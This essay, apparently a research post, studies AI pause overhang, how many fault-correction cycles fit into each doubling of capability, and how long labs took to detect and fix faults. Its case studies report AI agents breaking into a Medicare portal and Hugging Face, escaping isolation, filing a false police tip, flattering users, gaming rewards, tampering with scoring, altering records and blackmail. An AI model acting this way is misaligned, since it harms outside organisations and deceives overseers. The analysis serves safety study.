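If people learn most from strong models, a month of working with them is worth more than a month before they arrive. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies this to safety researchers, governments and the public. Researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems during takeoff and may do most of their useful work then. Governments tend to regulate in response to past events, and the public learns to live with AI by using it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that by the time of takeoff people will know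 more about what dangerous models look like, and perhaps about what to do.

So it could make sense to give up some time later for more time now. A commenter on the *Short timelines* post estimated how much time a pause would gain and lose. He guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. If a pause stops work on algorithms for six months while hardware keeps improving, developers quickly make up about half of the lost progress afterwards, so the world gains six months at today's level and loses three at a higher one. That is a net gain of three months if all months are worth the same, but the pause does harm if a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another commenter estimated that one late month is worth ten early ones for alignment research, in which case the pause loses the equivalent of 30 early months and gains six.

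The right ratio depends on the work. Experiments and regulation gain most from late months. Serial research doesn't gain from them and needs to have started long before. Soares expects more researchers and money to arrive once AGI is close, but at best only a handful of years to use them.

There may not be a long interval to save up for. One commenter on his note guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. Another replied that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of.

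Sam Altman based a strategy on the value of having more time late in AI development. In February 2023 he published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said a gradual transition would let people understand what was happening and put regulation in place. A passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* divides possible futures by short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and calls short timelines with slow takeoff the safest combination. Altman's reasons were that short timelines seem "more amenable to coordination" and leave less unused computing power, and that a slow takeoff gives people longer to solve the safety problem by experiment.

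The *Short timelines* post describes conditions that favored coordination in 2023. Only a few companies could build the strongest models. All of them were Western, most said they took the risks seriously, and they needed so much computing power that everybody could see who they were. But this advantage helps only if companies use it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought OpenAI had wasted it by releasing ChatGPT, which shortened timelines and intensified the race.

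Altman's suggestion that short timelines lead to a slow takeoff is also doubtful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares a world in which AI automates AI research in 2027 with one in which this happens later. In the later world, governments and companies have had time to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.

His point about unused computing power is a better argument against stopping than for hurrying, since developers who work steadily towards AGI for ten years need not build up a large surplus either.

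*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* makes the simpler complaint that Altman later set out to increase the world's supply of AI chips. Someone who wants computing power to be scarce when AGI arrives should not be adding to it. Companies might use the new chips as fast as factories make them, which would prevent a surplus, but then progress would be faster and takeoff shorter.

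### How a pause can end in a jump

Overhang is the main reason to fear that gaining calendar time could make AI progress less continuous. Suppose a government bans larger training runs for five years while chips and methods keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train with five years of improvements, and their first models may be far stronger than the last ones before the ban.

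How bad this is depends on how much of the lost progress developers recover. For example, the slow, smooth takeoff, with one doubling of capability a year for ten years, could pause for five years after the fourth doubling.

- **Full recovery.** Capability leaps by five doublings in year nine, and takeoff ends in year ten, exactly when it would have ended anyway. The pause has gained no time and has removed five years of intermediate systems.
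- **No recovery.** Progress resumes from the fourth doubling at the old rate, and takeoff ends in year 15. The pause has gained five years and caused no jump.
- **Half recovery.** Capability leaps by two and a half doublings, and takeoff ends halfway through year 13. People have two and a half more years, but they never see a system at the levels that the leap skipped.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who raise this problem often fail to say whether they think a pause does harm or only helps less than hoped. Half recovery could have either effect, depending on whether people would have learned more from the skipped systems than they did from the extra years.

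Estimates of the jump can be alarming. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* multiplied several kinds of growth together and concluded that a three-year pause would end in a 32,000-fold increase. The historical evidence is more reassuring. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a case in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when somebody fitted a car with a jet engine. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

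The comparison with AI is loose, because few people cared about the land speed record, whereas AI companies would have strong reasons to start training the day a pause ended. AI may already have had an overhang, if gw is right about OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. A technical failure caused that one, but a ban on large training runs would produce the same kind of overhang if researchers were still free to work on methods.

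Several things would shrink a store. Developers learn by building, and AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the same people did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause would also cut demand for AI chips, so companies would design and make fewer of them. Temporary bans also seldom end all at once. In 1975, for example, biologists replaced a short ban on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines.

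Investors may not come back after a pause either. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, because AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart. He sees this as a reason not to pause, since he thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. For people who fear a jump, though, an AI winter would be good news.

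Governments could design a pause so that less unused capacity builds up, for example by limiting chip production as well as training. Chip production depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of them could slow everybody down, leaving less hardware to apply when the limits ended. Governments could also raise the ceiling on training runs gradually instead of removing it on a set date, as AI Impacts suggests, so that developers use up the built-up capacity in small steps and safety researchers get to study each one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) similarly calls it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position, and prefers to "flatten the curve" by choosing how fast development goes.

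Continuing at full speed would not remove the overhang, because a model needs far more computing power to train than to run. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and needs about eight to run it. By that estimate, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that at first needed much of the world's hardware might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand AIs, all smarter than people and thinking thousands of times as fast. So a company can use every chip it has and still face a fast takeoff. In the comments on the *Short timelines* post, one of its writers conceded that developers probably have more direct control over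 when takeoff starts than over how fast it goes.

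## How many chances to correct a mistake fit into one doubling of capability?

Even if developers can't do much about the speed of takeoff, they may be able to correct faults faster. Whether a correction is fast enough depends on how quickly the models improve. Two months is a reasonable time to spend on a fix if capability doubles every two years, but far too long if it doubles every two weeks.

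### Cycles per doubling

The comparison needs three lengths of time:

- **T**, the doubling time, is how long a chosen measure of capability takes to double.
- **C**, the cycle time, is how long one round of detecting, diagnosing, fixing and checking takes.
- **L**, the feedback latency, is the delay between a fault arising and its fix being in force.

If capability doubles in time T and one correction cycle takes time C, then N = T/C correction cycles fit into each doubling. In the time L before a fix arrives, capability doubles L/T times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T).

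Latency is usually longer than cycle time. A fault can exist for weeks before anyone notices it, and a finished fix may have to wait for the next training run, as OpenAI's goblin fix did. A large company can fix more faults by running fifty cycles in parallel, but N counts only consecutive rounds, because each attempt has to build on the results of the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cycle takes six weeks and the latency is three months. Real faults vary enormously.

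| Capability doubles every | Cycles per doubling | Growth in capability before a fix is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 5 | 1.35 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.6 | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 0.7 | 8 times |

According to METR, time horizons doubled every seven months up to early 2025 and every 3.6 months in late 2026. The compressed takeoff has ten doublings in ten months, or one a month.

Having several cycles matters because first fixes often fail. If each attempt has a 60% chance of removing a fault, two attempts remove 84% of faults and five remove 99%. If capability doubles every month, a model twice as capable exists before anyone finishes the first attempt.

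As the doubling time shrinks, N falls in proportion, but capability growth before a fix rises much faster. Going from seven-month to one-month doublings divides N by seven, while growth before a fix goes from 35% to 700%. Quick fixes therefore matter far more when progress is fast. Halving the latency from three months to six weeks cuts that growth only from 35% to 16% with seven-month doublings, but from 700% to about 180% with one-month doublings.

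To keep the margin it had with seven-month doublings, a company would have to speed up its corrections by the same factor as its doublings. With 3.6-month doublings, it would need a cycle time of three weeks and a latency of under seven weeks. With monthly doublings, it would need a cycle time of six days and a latency of thirteen days. Some work can't be sped up that much. If fixing a fault requires a new concept that takes ten years to find, N is about 0.06 even with seven-month doublings. This is another form of Nate Soares's worry about serial research.

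### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Progress might also speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, so the second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7 and so on. These times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Real progress would have to depart from this curve at some point. But the curve has no jumps, so capability passes through every level.

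With a cycle time of 1.5 months, eight cycles fit into the first doubling, about three into the fifth and barely one into the tenth. N first falls below 1 at the eleventh doubling, which begins near month 54 and takes less than six weeks. When it begins, the team has completed more than 35 of the 40 cycles that fit into the five years, and every doubling so far has been long enough for at least one full cycle.

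Capability also grows more during a three-month delay in fixing a fault when the delay comes later in the curve. It grows by a factor of about 1.2 if the delay begins at the start and about seven if it begins near month 54. A fault that arises after month 57 isn't fixed before the curve ends. To keep eight cycles in every doubling, the team would have to shorten its cycles by 20% with each doubling, to less than five days by the eleventh.

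Time horizons may well follow a curve of roughly this shape. An AI that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives on a definite date, the doublings must get shorter on the way to it. Nobody knows how quickly they would shrink, and forecasts that assume shrinking doublings are very sensitive to that rate.

### A slow path with one big step

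Capability can grow slowly enough on average to allow several research cycles per doubling and still leave a team unprepared. If capability doubles four times in 28 months, a team working in six-week cycles gets about 20 cycles, or an average of five per doubling. The average would be the same if the first doubling happened gradually over 14 months, a single release then brought the other three with no cycles between them, and capability stayed flat for the remaining 14 months.

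The team completes ten cycles before the release and ten after it, but none on a system of intermediate capability. It has to apply what it learned from one model to another that is eight times as capable, the same growth it would face with monthly doublings and a three-month latency. Even cycles that took one afternoon wouldn't help, because there would be no intermediate system to run them on.

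If the largest release multiplies capability by J, capability can grow by a factor of J × 2^(L/T) between a fault and its fix. Reducing either factor alone leaves the other, so correction needs both small jumps and a latency L that is short compared with the doubling time T. More calendar time helps by lengthening T, but it doesn't reduce J.

### Feedback that arrives late

Control theory, the mathematics of steering things by feedback, has a standard result about errors that grow while the correction is on its way. Balancing a broom on one hand shows roughly how it works. The broom tips slowly enough for a person to see it leaning and move their hand underneath, whereas a pencil falls so quickly that the hand always moves too late.

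In the simplest version, an error x doubles every T if nobody interferes, so it grows at a rate a = ln 2/T, or about 0.69/T. Someone pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the size the error had a time L ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − L)

The push has to outweigh the growth, so k must be larger than a. But k can't be too large, because the person is reacting to old information. If it is, they keep pushing after the error has gone, overshoot, notice too late, and then overshoot by more in the other direction.

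We can estimate roughly where this happens. If the error changes slowly, its size a time L ago was about x − L·dx/dt. Substituting this into the equation gives (1 − kL)·dx/dt = (a − k)·x. When k is larger than a, the error shrinks only if kL is less than 1. So k must lie between a and 1/L, which is impossible once L reaches 1/a, or T/ln 2 (about 1.44T). The exact calculation gives the same limit on the delay.

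Simple proportional correction can hold an error only if the correction takes effect in less than 1.44T, the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If a fault gets worse as fast as capability grows, a three-month latency is short enough with seven-month and 3.6-month doublings but far too long with monthly ones, where the limit is about six weeks. On the accelerating curve, three months becomes too long at the ninth doubling, near month 50, about four months before N falls below 1.

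An overseer also has less room for misjudgement as the limit approaches. With seven-month doublings and a three-month delay, the correction can be anywhere from 1 to 4.7 times as strong as the growth, by the exact calculation. With 3.6-month doublings and the same delay, the range is 1 to 2.1, which an overseer who can't measure the problem precisely could easily miss.

The analogy with AI is loose, and it errs in both directions. It may be too pessimistic because a fault need not grow with capability, and because people can sometimes remove its cause instead of continually correcting its effects. For example, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, rather than applying a correction proportional to the error. People can also tolerate longer delays if they can predict how large the error will be when their correction takes effect, and size the correction to match.

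The limit may be too optimistic because the equation describes an error of a single known size that measurement can reveal. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test doesn't fit that description. The limit also concerns only whether an error eventually shrinks, and the error could grow large enough to do permanent damage before then.

### How long is a doubling now?

The best-known measurements of T come from METR's time horizons. METR draws a curve for each model that connects the length of a task with the model's chance of completing it. The usual form is

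log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, α stands for the model's ability and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Raising α by β doubles the horizon. It also raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, so a doubling is more than a change in the number of minutes.

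METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Doubling times have since shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

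With a six-week cycle, these doubling times give about 5 cycles per doubling historically, 4.4 in 2024, 3.2 in 2025 and 2.6 now. A company that corrects mistakes no faster than before now gets about half as many chances per doubling, even without a jump in capability.

Measurement errors affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Similarly, *(Updated)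 METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate are about ten times too long, but that this would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

Errors that grow with the length of the task could bend the trend, though. METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If the people who attempt the longest tasks are also the most skilled, those tasks will look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Modeling mistakes can also affect some horizons more than others. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. At today's pace, a 20% cut is a little over a month of progress.

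The data also aren't enough to tell whether doubling times are constant or shortening in a regular pattern. The difference matters for planning corrections for 2027, because constant doubling times would leave 2.6 cycles in each doubling, while shortening ones would leave fewer each time.

The speed of progress inside the companies is similarly uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) A team that used to have five cycles per doubling would now have between 1.7 and 3.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,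 so outsiders can't narrow that range themselves.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend misrepresents real work. He compares METR-style estimates with data on how agents perform inside Google and OpenAI, taking the OpenAI data from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An extrapolation for the best models in September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure is about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

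If he is right, doublings in messy everyday work take longer than 3.6 months, and more cycles fit into each of them. But staff choose their agents' jobs and probably pick harder ones as the agents improve, which would slow the rise in the internal figure. Some of the jobs may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Faults also need not grow at the same rate as everyday usefulness. A model's ability to find a loophole in a test may depend more on the clean, checkable work that METR measures.

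### Is there anything to double?

All of this assumes that one doubling is worth about as much as another. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has that property. A ten-degree rise is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but test scores only rank the people who took the test. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but that doesn't make them 50% better.

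Doubling also requires a measure with a true zero. Water at 2°C isn't twice as hot as water at 1°C. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero either. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it changed the scale, so "twice the score" would have meant something different on each scale.

Time horizons have a zero, and two hours is twice as long as one, but Lewis objects that time is a poor stand-in for ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability were proportional to time, AI would have gained more ability in the few months between them than in its entire history before that.

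He suspects that the exponential curve reflects how long tasks take people as much as how AI improves. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so if AI ability improved steadily, time horizons would grow exponentially. The raw results fit this idea, since each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks.

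If the logarithm of the time horizon tracks ability, each doubling is an equal step, and N, the number of cycles per doubling, is as meaningful as before. But the growth figures should be dropped, because a model that is three doublings ahead when the fix arrives is three steps stronger, and calling it "eight times as capable" adds nothing.

But doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's equation, where t is the time a task takes people, with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve shows how a task's difficulty for AIs depends on t, and it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI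 than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Anthropic's figures can show correction getting easier or harder, depending on how much weight the early doublings get. They put Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. That is 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second, so with six-week cycles N rose from 1.9 to 2.9. But nearly three of the first year's doublings were in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. If those count for nothing, which exaggerates the effect, the first year had only 1.6 doublings and N fell from 5.5 to 2.9.

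Lewis thinks a similar problem could explain the acceleration of 2024. METR's tasks combine short, single actions with longer jobs made up of many actions. Small gains in ability have a larger effect on longer jobs, as they do on a cyberattack that needs twenty steps in a row. The best models' scores would therefore start to climb faster once they reached the longer jobs, even if ability rose at a constant rate. They did start to climb faster at about that point.

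Joining the two sets can lower a model's time horizon when the model does better. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed cuts its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a loss of about six weeks of progress, or one correction cycle.

The benchmarks behind Epoch's index changed at about the same time. Those released since 2024 separate slightly stronger models from slightly weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do, and many test the reasoning that newer models are good at. If Lewis is right, the agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons is weaker evidence of a speed-up, because both measures may share the same flaw. WeirdML, which had no such change, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive,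 and it doesn't obviously explain why doubling times kept getting shorter in 2025 and 2026.

### Counting without a scale

The dates of events don't depend on how we scale capability. Suppose one model tries to sabotage its overseers clumsily and a later one does it well. The two events are the same number of weeks apart on any capability scale, so the same number of correction cycles fits between them. The safest way to define N is therefore to count correction cycles between two named events.

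For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were announced just under nine weeks apart, enough time for one six-week cycle and part of another. The size of the step between them is debatable.

The events have to be things models can do, because companies decide how often to release models. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a much stronger model, Claude Cthulhu, which it could release in one step or in a hundred small ones. Counting cycles per release would give very different answers, even if Claude Cthulhu arrived on the same day in both cases.

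The control-theory limit doesn't require a scale of capability either. It depends on T, the time the error takes to double, and many errors have natural units with a true zero, such as the number of goblins in a million answers or the share of test runs in which an agent cheats. If cheating doubles every two months, the limit on the delay is about 2.9 months, so a three-month delay is slightly too long for simple proportional correction.

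## How long does it take to find and fix a fault in an AI system?

OpenAI once released a fault in ChatGPT and removed it four days later. Anthropic took at least six months to discover that a model it was testing had broken into another organisation's computers. Most of the difference comes from how long it took anyone to notice.

We can divide the time it takes to find and fix a fault into seven stages: occurrence, detection, disclosure to the people affected, diagnosis, fix, verification and release of a corrected model. A fault usually arises during training, but the earliest date anyone can establish may be when it first caused harm. The order of the stages varies because companies often contain a fault before they understand it.

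### Four days to withdraw a flattering chatbot

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours.

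OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) appeared the following Friday and gave a first diagnosis. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, which had each looked good on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

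OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process.

### Months to notice what an agent did

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

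Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had made the breach public by 24 September. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

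Anthropic had a similar delay with a smaller fault. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On the Philadelphia police's page about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited filling in forms.

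An Anthropic AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder went to spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the tip and other cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

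Delays of months were common in 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in mid-September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that these included two cases that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

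### Early signs and a late response

Detection can happen in stages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

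In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service. The staff handling it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it six weeks earlier.

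On 19 July another alert led to a full investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and disclosed its role on the 21st, five days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. Staff saw the first signs within about two weeks, but the company didn't understand what they meant for another seven weeks. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule shortens the time between noticing a fault and acting on it, but it wouldn't have helped in late May, when the first observers didn't raise an alarm.

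Diagnosis took longer than disclosure. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Their investigation didn't cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned repairs.

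### One company's disclosure is another's detection

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on 30 July.

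In one day, a search of 141,006 test runs found a problem that had gone unnoticed for about three months. The evidence had been in the company's records all along, but nobody had looked for it.

The quick search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious.

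The table gives the delays in days, using 19 July as the detection date in the Hugging Face case. A dash marks a stage without a clear date.

| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to first containment or repair | Detection to first published diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | 2 | within 5 | under 1 | 5 |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | 54 | 29 | 33 (repairs to the portal) | – |
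| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 | 9 | within 11 | 11 |
| Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | 68 | 2 | under 1 | 38 |
| Claude's three break-ins, from April 2026 | 85 to 114 | 3 | under 1 | 38 |
| Claude's fourth break-in, January 2026 | at least 182 | within 39 | – | within 39 |

Detection took longest in every case except GPT-4o. It took up 54 of the 83 days before Services Australia heard from OpenAI, and 72 of the 81 before the Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic. These figures start from the first known incident, so they probably understate how long the faults existed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, may have been prone to sending false information through a form since its release in October 2025. The table has no column for verification because companies seldom announce when they finish it.

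### Why some faults give quick feedback

The flattering update reached a huge number of people at once, and each of them could see the fault in a single answer. The fault was also easy to reproduce, since anyone could describe a bad plan to the model and get an approving answer. But users don't necessarily report the faults they see. Many liked this one, and their ratings had helped cause it.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Repeating those tests 10,000 times would give roughly a one in three chance of seeing it happen, and a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Two of the three incidents happened in a single run each, so if Anthropic had sampled one transcript in ten, it would have had a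 10% chance of catching each of them.

Agents that work alone for hours also leave records that are hard to interpret. An agent may take thousands of actions, any one of which can look harmless or even correct. In a hacking exercise, the agent is supposed to break into servers, so a reviewer must know whether a server is real to recognise a fault. The victims may not notice either. Claude broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the activity.

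Some faults show up only under unusual conditions. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. The incident also depended on agents that put an enormous amount of reasoning into each task and could communicate with others in the same position. A short test with solvable tasks would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI reports that its standard ChatGPT setup cuts the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so ordinary users would rarely have seen this behaviour.

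A developer can find even a hidden fault quickly by watching for it during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview started to write notes to "the reviewer" in February, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Because staff were reading the model's output as it learned, Anthropic lost only three days of training when it went back to an earlier version of the model, changed the training tasks and resumed.

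By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Its monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, so a backlog built up. In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system, flagging more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Better monitors can therefore shift the delay from detecting faults to waiting for people to judge them, unless AI can also do some of the judging.

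### A patched symptom is not a completed cycle

On 5 July, OpenAI's security team closed the route that agents had used to gain extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, which also wiped the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had found other ways to communicate and reach the internet, and they went on to attack Hugging Face. The repair took about three days and worked for less than one day. It closed the route but left the agents inclined to look for others. OpenAI later traced this partly to training runs that had rewarded them for probing their surroundings.

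A rollback is more reliable, because developers already know the old version lacks the new fault. But OpenAI didn't learn how to use ratings in training without encouraging flattery by restoring the earlier GPT-4o. The lasting corrections were a test for flattery before each launch and a rule that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release.

Anthropic's hacking incidents needed two repairs. The company sealed the test environments fairly quickly. It also had to correct the causes of the models' behavior, and it named two: the models explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

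Sealing the environments couldn't correct either tendency. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, then replayed it. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions.

To test what might cause such behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did much less of this in the same simulations. The experiment makes it more likely that cheating in training contributed to the real incidents, though other causes may have mattered too.

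Even a verified fix can be too narrow, because a model can pass the test that exposed a fault and still have a wider tendency that the test doesn't cover. Anthropic traced its models' blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim that newer models no longer do it. But later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe related failures in new scenarios, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

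Suspending internet access during evaluations is similarly limited, because it prevents more false tips but also removes the conditions in which the fault appeared. Anthropic can build imitation websites with forms, but its models may recognise those as tests. A rule against submitting forms would cover only one gap in the instructions. To complete the cycle, Anthropic would need to show that the model stops when its instructions don't say whether an action is allowed.

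### New models arrive before the lessons do

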